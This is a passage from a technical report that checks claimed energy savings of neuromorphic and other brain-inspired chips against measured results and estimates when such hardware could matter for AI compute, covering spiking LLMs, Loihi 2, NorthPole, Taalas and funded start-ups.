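Another commenter in the prize thread thought the question mattered little for AI. Even if a human-level AI used 1,000 times as much power as a brain, its electricity would cost $2 an hour (20 kilowatts at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour), less than the local minimum wage. Cannell agreed that the supply of GPUs was then the main constraint but argued that energy would matter for robots and at very large scale. He put the world's energy production at less than 5 terawatts, which could run at most 250 million such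 AIs. At 20 watts each, the same supply could run 250 billion.

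## Checking the savings against measured results

In tests published in 2026, brain-inspired chips used between a quarter and less than a ten-thousandth of the energy of the conventional hardware they were compared with. A spiking language model on a GPU used about three times as much energy as an ordinary one. Much of this spread comes from the choice of comparison, so six questions are worth asking about any claimed saving:

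- Did both systems do the same task equally well?
- Did the energy figures cover the same parts of each system, including idle power, memory and any helper processor?
- Did the researchers measure the energy, or did they count operations and assume an energy for each?
- Did the conventional system suit the job, and did anyone tune its software?
- How many inputs did the conventional system process together?
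- How fast did each system run? Energy is power multiplied by time, so a chip that draws very little power can use less energy and still be too slow.

### A brain implant controller

In *Neuromorphic Energy-Aware Learning for Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation*, Nguyen, Josephson and colleagues (2026) trained a small spiking network to control an implant for Parkinson's disease. The network takes in one second of activity from a simulated brain circuit, then raises, lowers or maintains the frequency, strength and pulse width of the implant's electrical stimulation. They ran it on SynSense's XyloAudio 3, a low-power spiking chip, and ran a similar conventional network on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with a built-in GPU.

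| | Xylo, spiking | Jetson, conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.52 mW | 5,700 mW |
| Time per decision | 315 ms | 0.81 ms |
| Energy per decision | 0.164 mJ | 4.61 mJ |

The Xylo drew about 11,000 times less power but took about 390 times longer, so it used 28 times less energy per decision. The delay is acceptable here because the implant responds to a signal that changes over about a second.

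The Jetson was a poor match for so small a network. The conventional network has only about 28,000 weights, so 4.61 mJ is roughly 166,000 pJ per multiply-add, compared with about 2 pJ for an A100 at full load. Almost all of the Jetson's energy therefore went on keeping a general-purpose computer running. The comparison also sets the energy used by the Xylo chip alone against that used by the whole Jetson module. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a low-power microcontroller would narrow the gap.

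Fixed power probably accounts for most of the Xylo's energy use too. Its network performs 16.8 synaptic operations per millisecond of brain activity, or about 17,000 per decision. Each operation therefore takes roughly 10,000 pJ, compared with about 7 pJ on Hala Point at its peak rate.

The 28-fold figure could still understate the benefit to a patient, because it counts the Jetson's energy use only during the 0.81 milliseconds each decision takes. If the Jetson stayed at full power between decisions, the relevant ratio would be the 11,000-fold difference in power. The Jetson would then drain a 5-watt-hour implant battery in under an hour, whereas the Xylo's computing alone would take more than a year.

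In simulation, the spiking network reduced the harmful brain rhythm by about 45 per cent. The conventional network learned to turn the stimulation almost off, which saved charge but left the rhythm untreated. A second conventional network, with memory of earlier inputs, held every setting at its maximum. The hardware measurements are still valid, because a network's energy use barely depends on how well its weights perform the task. But they give the energy of running a network of that size, and a conventional controller that worked might be larger or smaller.

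### A drone and its idle power

Jiang, Zhou and Fang (2026), in *Towards bio-inspired visual navigation*, compared spiking and conventional versions of their drone control software that were nearly equal in quality. In simulated flights, each version reached the target in 139 of 144 trials, although the spiking version's paths were 3 to 5 per cent longer. A real drone running the spiking version succeeded in seven of ten indoor flights and nine of ten outdoor flights.

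The navigation part of the spiking software ran on Kapoho Bay, a small Intel device built around first-generation Loihi chips. Its conventional counterpart ran on a desktop GPU and on the Jetson Orin NX, a GPU module for robots, in two power modes.

| Device | Power above idle (W) | Decisions per second | Energy per decision (mJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 desktop GPU | 43 | 2,078 | 20.69 |
| Jetson Orin NX, 25 W mode | 5.3 | 805 | 6.55 |
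| Jetson Orin NX, 10 W mode | 2.0 | 649 | 3.02 |
| Kapoho Bay | 0.14 | 172 | 0.81 |

The saving is 25-fold against the desktop GPU, an RTX 4090, 8-fold against the Jetson in its faster mode, and less than 4-fold against the Jetson in its power-saving mode. The last figure is the fairest comparison because an RTX 4090 is impractical on a small drone.

Jiang and colleagues subtracted each device's idle power before calculating these energies. This favours slow devices, which draw idle power for longer on each decision. At 172 decisions per second, every watt of idle power would add 5.8 mJ per decision, about seven times the figure reported for Kapoho Bay. At the Jetson's 649 decisions per second, a watt would add 1.5 mJ. The true saving could therefore be larger or smaller, depending on how much power each device draws at rest.

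The drone also needed its Jetson, because Kapoho Bay had too little capacity for the networks that estimate depth and extract features from the camera images. These ran on the Jetson as simulated spiking networks. Kapoho Bay couldn't connect directly to the drone's computer either, so a separate desktop-type machine relayed the data by radio. The energy table doesn't include the Jetson's share of the work or the relay.

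### Fast steps and slow loading

The largest savings come from a test with a very small workload. Nourse and Quinn (2026), in *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware*, built a ring of spiking neurons in which only one neuron is active at a time. Activity moves around the ring at an adjustable speed and traces a curve, which a robot could use for rhythmic movements such as walking. They calculated the weights rather than training them. The simulated and hardware versions of their neuron model fired at exactly the same steps.

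A SpiNNaker2 chip took 5 to 12 microseconds per simulation step, while an RTX 4070 desktop GPU took 2.4 milliseconds and an Intel desktop processor took 1.1 to 2.4 milliseconds. SpiNNaker2 was about 90 to 480 times faster than the other two. Over 150 steps, it used 0.3 to 0.8 millijoules, compared with 2.1 to 2.6 joules for the Intel processor and 15 to 18 joules for the GPU.

The GPU took about the same time for rings of 4 neurons as for rings of 512, which suggests that it spent most of each step starting small operations rather than calculating. The A100 had the same problem in the comparison that gave the phase-change chip a 478-fold speedup. Nourse and Quinn say that they didn't fully optimise the software for each device, though they expect the advantage to remain after full optimisation.

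They also measured the energy for loading the network onto each device and, on SpiNNaker2, for reading the results back. This interfacing took 10 to 100 times as much energy on SpiNNaker2 as on the GPU or the processor. It also affects the figure for the run itself, because they recorded the chip's energy over the whole session and assigned a share to the simulation based on how long it lasted. If the chip draws more power while simulating than while loading, the true energy of the run is higher than 0.3 to 0.8 mJ.

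A longer run spreads the loading energy over more steps. The desktop processor uses about 15 mJ per step and SpiNNaker2 uses almost nothing, so SpiNNaker2 needs about 650 steps to make up each extra 10 joules of interfacing energy. A robot that runs all day would recover this almost immediately. For now, though, the chip's programming tools don't let this type of neuron respond to new input during a run, so the chip has to store all its input spikes in advance. It can hold a ring of 524 neurons for 150 steps but only 35 neurons for 5,000 steps, and even 5,000 steps last well under a tenth of a second.

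These three tests support the claim that brain-inspired chips save energy on small, continuous jobs that handle one input at a time. The measured ratios wouldn't carry over to a data centre, because the conventional devices in the tests used so little of their energy for arithmetic.

### Energy calculated from operation counts

Many published energy savings are calculated, not measured. Researchers count the multiply-adds in a conventional network and the additions in a spiking one, then multiply each count by a standard energy per operation. Two widely used figures, both from 45-nanometre chips, are 4.6 pJ for a multiply-add and 0.9 pJ for an addition.

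Jiang and colleagues used this method for the drone's camera-processing networks. They counted 563.18 million multiply-adds in the conventional version and 563.02 million additions in the spiking one. The spiking network therefore skipped almost no operations, and the claimed fivefold saving is 4.6 divided by 0.9. No one measured the saving, and the network ran on a Jetson.

The ratio between the two constants is also out of date. With Lemieux and Overton's figures for a 7-nanometre process, removing the multiplication reduces energy by a factor of about 1.6 instead of 5. Neither set of constants includes the energy that both networks use to read the weight.

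*Spike-driven Large Language Model* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method and makes one of the most ambitious claims for language models. The team converted existing models of 7 to 14 billion weights to spikes, including versions of Meta's LLaMA and Alibaba's Qwen. They rounded each activation to a small whole number, then sent it as a train of spikes with values of −1, 0 or 1. A value of 3, for example, becomes three positive spikes spread over eight time steps. The receiving neurons then only add or subtract weights.

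The next table gives their results for LLaMA3-8B. The question tests cover common sense, simple science and reading. The maths problems come from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. A dash means they reported no result.

| Version | Question tests, average (%) | Maths problems (%) | Calculated energy (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.2 | 48.6 | 36.67 |
| Conventional, 4-bit | 66.2 | – | 4.58 |
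| Spiking, 4-bit weights, 8 steps | 66.7 | 18.8 | 0.75 |
| Spiking, 4-bit weights, 16 steps | – | 31.8 | 1.51 |
| Conventional, 6-bit | 73.6 | – | 10.31 |
| Spiking, 6-bit weights, 32 steps | 74.0 | 46.6 | 4.58 |

At 4 bits, the spiking version scores about as well as the conventional one on the question tests, and its calculated energy use is a sixth as high. But it solves fewer than half as many maths problems as the original. Restoring most of that ability takes 6-bit weights and 32 steps, and its calculated energy use is then 2.3 times lower than a conventional 6-bit model's. If the calculation used the 7-nanometre ratio between the energy of an addition and a multiply-add instead of the 45-nanometre one, the spiking version would use about 1.5 times as much energy as the conventional model. This adjustment is rough because the 7-nanometre figures are for wider numbers.

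Reducing the number of spikes also lowers accuracy. In one group of layers in LLaMA2-7B, an older model, Xu and colleagues lowered the share of neurons firing at each step from 22 to 10 per cent. The average score on the question tests fell from 66.4 to 60.4 per cent, close to that of the conventional 4-bit version.

The operation counts correspond to about 1,000 tokens, so the 8-step version of LLaMA3-8B would use about 0.75 mJ per token for arithmetic alone. Based on the memory figures given earlier, a GPU serving one user would need another 110 to 380 mJ per token to fetch 8 billion 4-bit weights. A spiking machine that stored the weights beside its circuits would avoid these fetches, but it would need about 240 Loihi 2 chips.

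Such a machine would also have to handle many spikes, since each neuron in the 8-step version sends about 1.7 per token. Under the break-even rule, a machine with Hala Point's energy per operation would use less energy at that rate than an H100 serving one user, but not less than an H100 serving hundreds. Xu and colleagues describe such calculations as a way to compare algorithms qualitatively, leaving aside the details of particular hardware.

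### A spiking language model measured on a GPU

Liu (2026) measured power use in *SymbolicLight V1*, but only on conventional hardware. The model has 194 million weights and was trained on 3 billion tokens of Chinese, English and computer code. It is a hybrid in which spikes feed some layers and ordinary continuous numbers carry information through the rest. For comparison, Liu trained a 201-million-weight version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model design, on the same amount of text.

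Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. SymbolicLight's perplexity averaged 8.90 over four training runs, while the GPT-2 model reached 8.27. A smaller GPT-2 with 123 million weights reached 8.96, so the spiking model needed about 60 per cent more weights for about the same perplexity.

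The true gap could be wider. A similar GPT-2 model, trained on the same number of tokens on another machine, reached 6.97, but only a summary of that run remains. Liu also couldn't confirm that the test text was absent from the training data. SymbolicLight and the 201-million-weight GPT-2 were about equally accurate on five standard tests, but models this small do little better than chance on two of them.

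| Device | Model | Tokens per second | Power (W) | Energy per token (mJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti GPU | SymbolicLight | 22.8 | 65 | 2,848 |
| RTX 2080 Ti GPU | GPT-2, 201 million | 91.5 | 83 | 905 |
| Ryzen 7 processor | SymbolicLight | 19.8 | 90 | 4,559 |
| Ryzen 7 processor | GPT-2, 201 million | 24.6 | 92 | 3,752 |

On the GPU, SymbolicLight drew 22 per cent less power but generated tokens at a quarter of the speed, so it used 3.1 times as much energy per token. On the ordinary processor, it used 1.2 times as much. The GPU figures are approximate because Liu measured power only once per test, after the test ended.

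Here too, most of the energy did not go to useful work. Based on the figures for data-centre memory, fetching 201 million 16-bit weights takes about 11 to 38 mJ, a small part of GPT-2's 905 mJ. A GPU generating one short text from a tiny model is idle most of the time. A test with a larger model and many users would show more clearly how much energy the spikes themselves use.

SpikingBrain (2025), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, is a much larger example. Its developers took an existing conventional model and continued training it with a more efficient architecture, on GPUs made by the Chinese company MetaX. Their estimate of the energy that spikes could save is also based on operation counts, so SpikingBrain doesn't provide the missing measurement on a spiking chip.

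### Why spikes save little on a GPU

About 90 per cent of the spike values in SymbolicLight's encoder, the first stage of the model, are zero. These zeros save almost nothing on a GPU, because a tensor core spends as much time on a zero as on any other number in the blocks it multiplies. Liu used ordinary dense routines throughout.

Software could skip a block if all its inputs were zero, but that rarely happens. If each input is independently zero 90 per cent of the time, the chance that 32 neighbouring inputs are all zero is 0.9³², or about 3 per cent. To skip individual zeros, the GPU would have to list the active inputs and fetch their weights from scattered places in memory, which can take longer than multiplying by the zeros.

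A GPU serving one user could benefit from sparse activity, because it doesn't need to fetch a weight whose input is zero. With 16 users sharing each fetch, it can skip a weight only if that input is zero for all of them, which happens about 18 per cent of the time. Serving more users together, the main way to make a GPU efficient, therefore removes most of this benefit.

Time steps create a separate problem. A GPU that processed the eight-step spike trains of Xu and colleagues one step at a time would repeat each layer's work eight times. It could get the same answer by adding up each neuron's spikes and multiplying the totals by the weights once. But those totals are the whole numbers from which the spike trains were made, so the GPU would then be running an ordinary low-precision model without spikes.

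A GPU also has to update the neurons' voltages one step at a time, so SymbolicLight gained less from the GPU than GPT-2 did. SymbolicLight ran only 15 per cent faster on the GPU than on the ordinary processor, while GPT-2 ran 3.7 times faster.

A poor result on a GPU therefore doesn't show whether a model would do well or badly on a spiking chip. In SymbolicLight, only two of the main layer types receive spikes, and the rest would still need ordinary multiplication on such a chip.

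### Running language models on Loihi 2

At least one language model has run on Loihi 2 itself. Each of its weights is −1, 0 or 1, so the hardware subtracts, ignores or adds each input instead of multiplying it. A weight with three possible values carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. The activations remain 16-bit numbers, so the model depends on Loihi 2's graded spikes.

Xu and colleagues' summary says the Loihi 2 system used up to 10 times less energy than edge GPUs, which are small GPUs for devices such as robots and cameras, and had 4 times their throughput. If both figures came from the same test, the system drew about 40 per cent as much power as the GPU. Another published account of the work reports smaller gains.

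Both accounts could be right, because the ratio depends on what the systems are doing. In prefill, a multi-chip system can work on many prompt tokens at once, with each chip handling its own layers. In decode, each new token has to pass through all the layers before the next can start, so most of the chips are idle at any moment. The ratio also depends on which model the GPU runs. Unless it runs the same model as the multi-chip system, the comparison reflects differences in model design as well as hardware.

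Neither ratio applies to a data centre, because an edge GPU usually serves only one user.

### NorthPole without spikes

IBM's NorthPole, introduced in 2023, helps separate the benefit of local memory from the benefit of spikes. Each core has memory beside its arithmetic circuits, and a model's weights stay there while it runs. The chip otherwise works like an ordinary digital processor. It uses numbers of 8 bits or fewer and calculates every value in a layer instead of waiting for spikes.

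IBM has run a language model of a few billion weights on a group of NorthPole cards, with each card holding part of the model. IBM reported faster responses and better energy efficiency than GPUs. Because NorthPole doesn't use spikes, none of that advantage can come from event-driven signalling. The chip also runs conventional models without converting their activations into spike trains, which avoids the errors that conversion introduces.

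IBM's largest energy advantage is over a GPU running at its lowest latency (the delay before each token), which requires the GPU to serve few users at once. On the earlier figures for an H100 using 8-bit numbers, processing one token per fetch takes 35 to 90 times as much energy per multiply-add as processing 256. The advantage could therefore shrink to almost nothing if the same GPU ran in its most energy-efficient mode. IBM's result matters most for services that need very quick answers, such as live speech.

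Like other chips that rely on on-chip memory, NorthPole is limited by how much it can store. The example model of 100 billion weights would need as much silicon as about 900 H100s at the density of the fully digital in-memory chip in IBM and Micron's comparison, though NorthPole's density is different.

### Training still happens on GPUs

No competitive language model appears to have been trained on brain-inspired hardware. Liu trained SymbolicLight on NVIDIA GPUs, and SpikingBrain's developers also used GPUs. Xu and colleagues converted already trained models into spiking networks instead of training one from scratch. Even the small implant and drone controllers were trained in software before running on spiking chips.

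Spikes are difficult to train because a neuron either fires or doesn't. A slight change in a weight usually has no effect on the output, so the usual calculation of how much each weight contributed to the error gives zero. Researchers get round this by using a smooth substitute for the spike during the backward pass. SymbolicLight uses

g(a) = 1 ÷ (1 + 4a²)

where a is the distance between the neuron's voltage and its threshold. At the threshold g is 1. At a distance of 0.5 it falls to 0.5, and at 1.5 to 0.1. The weights leading to a neuron that came close to firing can therefore still change.

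This substitute removes much of the benefit of sparsity. A silent neuron sends no spike forward, but it still has a non-zero g, so the computer has to include it in the backward pass. The computer must also store the neurons' voltages from every step until that pass ends. An event-driven chip would therefore save less energy on training than on inference, and it would need much more memory for training.

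Each SymbolicLight training run took between 16 and 28 hours on four NVIDIA A800 GPUs, while the 123-million-weight GPT-2 took 3.5 hours on the same number of tokens. The spiking model is larger and its software is less mature, so spikes don't account for the whole difference.

Some spiking chips, including the first Loihi, can change their own synapses using local rules, which adjust a synapse according to the activity of the neurons it connects. These rules can help a device adapt to a new sensor or learn a simple pattern. But training a language model requires calculating how a weight in an early layer of a deep network affected an error at the output, which these rules don't do.

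The scale is also much smaller. The largest SymbolicLight model has about 870 million weights and was trained on 48.8 billion tokens. By the usual count of six FLOP per weight per token, training took about 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At 40 per cent of its peak speed, Colossus could do that much arithmetic in about three seconds.

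## Estimating when new hardware could matter

A brain-inspired chip that becomes competitive in 2040 would not change a forecast of AI in 2030. Rager and Webster left it to forecasting experts to judge whether the hardware is developing too slowly to matter.

Forecasting platforms have asked narrower questions. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Which of the following companies will announce a new neuromorphic chip* covered four companies and closed in June 2023. Intel announced a new chip or system, but IBM, BrainChip and Qualcomm did not. The crowd had given each of those three a 2 or 3 per cent chance. The results list 0 per cent for Intel, which may be a display error. The question covered only announcements, so an accurate forecast is little evidence of whether the chips will be useful.

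In Metaculus' *Will photonic tensor cores be ubiquitous in machine learning by 2030?*, 96 forecasters put the chance at 13 per cent as of December 2024. Photonic cores, which multiply matrices with light, aren't brain-inspired, but they would have to displace the same GPUs as brain-inspired chips. Traders in a small Manifold betting market, *Will the first AI Superintelligence be installed on a classical computer*, put 70 per cent on a classical computer, 13 per cent on a quantum one and 15 per cent on something else. They could reasonably count a digital spiking chip as classical, so the 15 per cent isn't an estimate for brain-inspired hardware.

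Uptime Institute (2025), which advises data-centre operators, comes closer to what Rager and Webster asked for. It gives 2030 to 2040 as a possible range for wide deployment of neuromorphic computing but doesn't assign that range a probability. It also notes that neuromorphic systems have yet to show a clear advantage over conventional ones.

### Six stages from laboratory to data centre

A new kind of hardware has to pass through roughly six stages before it adds much to the world's AI compute. Researchers need a device that works reliably, then a process for making it in a chip factory, then a complete chip. Programmers need software for the chip, someone has to train a model that runs well on it, and buyers have to order it in large numbers. The stages can overlap, but a failure at any of them stops the rest.

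GPUs for deep learning are the obvious success to compare with spiking chips.

| Stage | GPUs for deep learning | Digital spiking chips |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable device | Ordinary transistors | Ordinary transistors |
| Factory process | Standard | Standard |
| Chip | Already on sale for video games | TrueNorth, 2014 |
| General software | CUDA, 2007 | Still fragmented in 2025 |
| Convincing model | AlexNet, 2012 | None for mainstream AI |
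| Large orders | 27,648 V100s in Summit by January 2019 | 35,000 chips in Dresden, 2025 |

CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running general programs on its GPUs, came out five years before AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition competition by a wide margin. The V100, a GPU with tensor cores, followed five years after AlexNet. GPU development could continue over those ten years because video game sales funded each new generation, but spiking chips have no such market. Kudithipudi and colleagues cite a forecast that sales of neuromorphic chips would reach $556.6 million by 2026, about 0.14 per cent of what the five largest technology companies spent on data centres in 2025.

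The two machines in the last row have similar numbers of chips, but that comparison makes spiking hardware look more established than it is. The Dresden machine is a single research system, and no commercial demand has followed it.

Spiking chips skipped the first two stages because ordinary factories can make them, but they have still spent twelve years on the next three. After TrueNorth, researchers found they could run deep-learning networks on this type of chip, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Neuromorphic Chips Are Destined for Deep Learning—or Obscurity*. That gave the chips useful programs to run, but it also put them in direct competition with GPUs on a workload GPUs already handled.

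No one knows when, or whether, a convincing spiking model will appear. If one appeared in 2027 and large orders followed as slowly as they did after AlexNet, spiking chips would reach data centres in quantity around 2033 or 2034, which is within Uptime Institute's range. Large orders could come sooner than they did after AlexNet, because buyers now have far more money and a stronger reason to save electricity.

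Hardware that needs a new device is at an earlier stage of development. Great Sky, an American company, builds analogue neural networks from superconducting circuits that communicate with light. The company says in Business News This Week's *Great Sky’s High-Speed AI Chips Analyze Fusion Plasmas* that its team has worked on the technology for over a decade, first at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In October 2026 it demonstrated a chip that handled a million measurements per second from a fusion experiment. The task was real but small, and the company planned to show a network ten times larger in December.

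Laboratory records are poor evidence that a product is near. According to IEEE Spectrum, Naveen Verma's laboratory at Princeton has the most energy-efficient neural-network computer yet built from magnetic memory. It also has a resistive-memory chip that can process a larger matrix than any other analogue AI system. Verma thinks neither has a commercial future.

Chips for small devices can reach customers sooner, because their buyers don't need them to run large models. *POLYN Technology Announces First Silicon-Implemented NASP Chip* (Oliver, 2025) reports that POLYN had made and tested an analogue neuromorphic chip and would take orders from January 2026. Sales of such chips could help pay for later generations, much as gaming sales did for GPUs, but the chips add almost nothing to the compute available for large AI models.

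### The moving baseline

Conventional chips keep improving while a rival passes through these stages. If a new device is A times as efficient as today's chips, arrives after t years, and conventional chips improve by a factor of g each year, its advantage on arrival is:

advantage on arrival = A ÷ gᵗ

TechTarget's *Is neuromorphic computing the future of AI hardware?* mentions a test in which Intel's Loihi 2 used 30 times less energy than a GPU to combine data from several sensors. Suppose a chip 30 times as efficient as today's GPUs on data-centre work were eight years away. If conventional chips became 1.4 times as efficient each year, they would be 14.8 times as efficient by then, and the new chip would be only about twice as efficient as they were.

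The result depends heavily on the yearly rate. The next table repeats the calculation with the efficiency trends described earlier. A lead below 1 means the new chip is less efficient than its rivals when it arrives.

| Trend for conventional chips | Factor per year | Gain in eight years | Lead left from 30× | Years until the lead is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, V100 to H100 | 1.28 | 7.2× | 4.2× | 13.8 |
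| Leading AI supercomputers | 1.34 | 10.4× | 2.9× | 11.6 |
| Round figure | 1.40 | 14.8× | 2.0× | 10.1 |
| Koomey's law | 1.56 | 35× | 0.9× | 7.6 |
| NVIDIA, P100 to H100 | 1.65 | 55× | 0.5× | 6.8 |

The supercomputer trend is the best guide of the five because it covers many machines and doesn't depend on the one-off gain from tensor cores. On that trend, the chip would still be worth buying if it cost no more than a GPU and ran the same models. But a 2.9-fold lead is small compared with the work of rewriting software and retraining engineers.

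The formula assumes that the new device does not improve. That is right for a company's target, which normally describes the finished product, but a prototype measured today may improve before it goes on sale. If a spiking chip improved 1.22-fold a year, the slower estimate for Intel's large systems, while conventional chips improved 1.34-fold, a 30-fold lead would shrink to about 14-fold in eight years. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether a claimed advantage describes the prototype or the finished product.

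Comparisons with old hardware can have the same problem. TechTarget also cites research from 2025 in which a neuromorphic chip used 99.5 per cent less energy than an NVIDIA GTX 1080 on a simple image task, a 200-fold saving. The GTX 1080 went on sale in 2016. If the energy efficiency of GPUs improved 1.34-fold a year over the following nine years, the saving against a 2025 GPU would be about 14-fold.

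The digital baseline can also improve suddenly. Tensordyne, a start-up in California and Germany, has sent a digital inference chip to be manufactured and claims it produces up to 17 times as many tokens per watt as NVIDIA's Blackwell systems, according to Converge Digest's *Tensordyne Tapes Out 3nm Napier* (2026). The chip uses logarithms to replace many multiplications with additions. The figure is the company's own and may apply only to a favourable workload. If it held generally, a device 30 times better than Blackwell would be only about 1.8 times better than this chip, which is built from ordinary transistors.

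Very large advantages survive delay much better than small ones. If rival chips become 1.34 times as efficient each year, a device 1,000 times as efficient as today's chips would still be about 230 times as efficient as its rivals after five years and 54 times after ten. For claims of that size, whether the efficiency figure is right matters much more than whether the product is late.

### The hardware lottery and the AlexNet moment

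Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware, even if other ideas are better. Kudithipudi and colleagues apply the term to their own field, brain-inspired computing. They argue that researchers neglect brain-inspired algorithms because no hardware runs them well, and companies don't build the hardware because no algorithm needs it.

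If that is correct, today's comparisons are biased against brain-inspired chips. Developers chose the design of language models partly because it keeps a GPU's arithmetic units busy, so a spiking chip has to run a network chosen to suit GPUs. A network designed for sparse spikes from the start might do better.

The argument doesn't establish that such a network exists. Supporters of any idea that lost out can blame bad luck, even if the idea would have failed on any hardware. The argument also gives forecasters a reason to expect a longer delay, because the new chip and the new algorithm must both succeed before either is useful.

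Kudithipudi and colleagues hope for an "AlexNet moment", a single result that convinces people outside the field. They point out that AlexNet ran on two GPUs, so a breakthrough might need only a small neuromorphic system. Larger machines would follow, as they did in deep learning.

The comparison with AlexNet has a weakness, because AlexNet's type of network had already matured on digit recognition and researchers could buy the GPUs in a shop. Neuromorphic researchers would first need an equally strong network. Kudithipudi and colleagues also complain that many prototypes sit in individual laboratories where outsiders can't use them. They add that neuromorphic computing lacks software that conventional AI has, such as tools that optimise a model for inference, run it across a cloud or translate it for different chips.

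Quantum computing attracted billions of dollars partly because of a mathematical proof that a quantum algorithm can factor large numbers far faster than any known conventional method, which matters for breaking codes. Kudithipudi and colleagues think the lack of a similar result has held back investment in neuromorphic hardware. Aimone's theorem about energy is a step towards such a result, but it doesn't cover the dense layers that language models use.

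### Ideas that conventional chips absorb

Conventional chipmakers can use ideas from neuromorphic computing before it succeeds. NVIDIA's GPUs already skip some zero weights, and each idea that chipmakers build into GPUs reduces the advantage of switching to other hardware.

Memory is the clearest example. Penn Engineering's *Scientists and U.S. Foundry Achieve 3D Chip Breakthrough to Accelerate AI* describes a three-dimensional chip that outperformed flat chips roughly tenfold in hardware tests and simulations. University laboratories had built such chips before, but a commercial factory made this one, a stage many brain-inspired devices haven't reached.

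Taalas, a Canadian start-up, builds a model's weights into the physical structure of the chip. The chip stores and uses the weights on the same die and needs no high-bandwidth memory. The company's first product, HC1, came out in February 2026 with the 8-billion-weight model Llama 3.1 8B built in. Taalas measured about 17,000 tokens per second, which it said was nearly nine times the speed of Cerebras's system at the time. In November, AMD, NVIDIA's main rival in GPUs, completed its purchase of Taalas for up to $2.9 billion, of which $1.4 billion depends on later conditions (*AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas*, 2026).

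HC1 keeps memory where the computation happens, so this report counts it as brain-inspired, like IBM's NorthPole. It also had its first model and a large buyer far sooner than any spiking chip. But its owner can't load a new model onto it, as they could with a GPU. Changing the model means making a new chip, which takes about two months, and the old chip loses its value when people stop using its model.

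AMD plans to use the technology alongside its GPUs but hasn't announced which products will contain it or when. If it ships in quantity, local memory could affect data centres several years before spike-based computing does, a difference that a single date for "neuromorphic hardware" would hide.

Spikes face more resistance from chip designers. Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, has criticized spiking systems for struggling to show clear and repeatable gains on commercially important workloads, TechTarget reports. His company has the most to lose if spiking systems succeed, but the tests of language models described earlier give his criticism some support. Abhishek Jadhav, who wrote the article, expects neuromorphic computing to remain a niche complement to GPUs in the near to medium term, mostly in small devices.

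### Start-ups, public programmes and their targets

Investors have put more money into brain-inspired computing since late 2025, mostly because of the targets companies have set. A dash means that a figure has not been reliably confirmed.

| Project | Money | Target | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconventional AI | $475 million, December 2025 | 1,000 times less energy | First test chip |
| Flourish | $500 million, June 2026 | AI on 20 to 50 watts | No working system shown |
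| 10X-Factor(y) | €30 million, ten-year plan | Up to 10,000 times the efficiency | Seven demonstrators planned |
| ARIA's Scaling Compute | – | – | Commissioned prototypes |

Unconventional AI wants to compute using the way circuits naturally behave over time. Its design uses coupled oscillators, which are circuits that each produce a repeating signal and pull one another into or out of step. The pattern they settle into gives the result, so the chip wouldn't have to fetch and multiply numbers one by one. The design is inspired by the brain but doesn't belong to any of the three families described earlier.

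In June 2026 Unconventional AI released Un-0, a model that generates images. The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model* notes that Un-0 ran on simulated oscillators because the hardware didn't yet exist. A simulation can show that the method produces images, but it can't measure the energy a real circuit would use. The company had not shown a language model by late October, according to Globes' *בכ-200 מיליון דולר*.

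Laboratory oscillator chips are still small. UVA Engineering reports moving from a chip with 30 oscillators and about 1,000 connections to one with 600 oscillators and about 30,000 connections. The smallest GPT-2 model mentioned earlier has 123 million weights, about 4,000 times the number of connections on the larger chip.

Naveen Rao, who founded and runs Unconventional AI, had planned on three years of research and five years to a product, which would be 2030 counting from the company's founding in September 2025. KSL's *Unconventional AI buys Israeli chip startup NeuReality to speed product development* reports that the company had made its first test chip by October 2026. Rao told the South Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo that he expected fast floating-point arithmetic to remain important for some time and his own chips to be used first for work poorly suited to conventional hardware.

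Buying NeuReality gives Unconventional AI about 40 more staff, roughly doubling its size, and adds experience with inference processors and network chips. Globes' *Energy efficient chip co Unconventional AI buys Israel’s NeuReality* reports an estimated price of $150–200 million and quotes Rao calling the 1,000-fold goal "a systems problem as much as a physics problem". His view is sensible because network equipment, ordinary processors and cooling would limit the energy savings even if the oscillators used no energy.

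A chip can also fail after it is built, as happened at Rao's earlier company, Nervana. He founded it in 2014 to build processors for deep learning, and Intel bought it in 2016 for about $400 million. Intel dropped Nervana's processor in 2020, after buying a second AI chip company, Habana Labs, even though Nervana's approach was conventional and Intel had its own factories.

Flourish plans to map real neurons and their connections, find what its founders call the brain's "core algorithm" and reproduce it in silicon. Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026) points out that neuroscientists don't know whether a single such algorithm exists. The company's target of 20 to 50 watts also means little until it says what it expects the system to do, since a laptop already runs small language models on that much power.

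The Dutch project 10X-Factor(y) is a group of universities and companies led by the University of Groningen. IO+'s *Brain-inspired computing gets €30M Dutch boost* (2026) reports that the Dutch Research Council is paying €9 million of the €30 million and partners are paying the rest. The project's demonstrators are for robotics, health monitoring and industrial automation, where a battery limits the power supply, so even complete success would change small devices first.

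ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, commissions prototypes of unusual AI hardware through its Scaling Compute programme. One is a chip from Signaloid, which ARIA will test on randomised linear algebra, a way of approximating large matrix calculations by sampling. AI Spectrum India reports that the first customer was due to receive samples between July and September 2026. The chip isn't a spiking processor, so the programme's results may strengthen the conventional baseline.

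Normal Computing aims to use up to 1,000 times less energy on selected tasks, a target similar to Unconventional AI's. It has sent its first chip, CN101, to be manufactured. The chip uses natural fluctuations in its circuits to do calculations that involve randomness. Neither company has yet published measurements on a large language model that support its target.

### AI-assisted chip design

AI tools might shorten some of the six stages. In August 2026 the start-up Architect Labs announced that its AI system had taken a specification written by two human architects and, in under two weeks, designed and verified an accelerator called Redwood. The system also wrote the firmware and the low-level programs that run AI models on the design.

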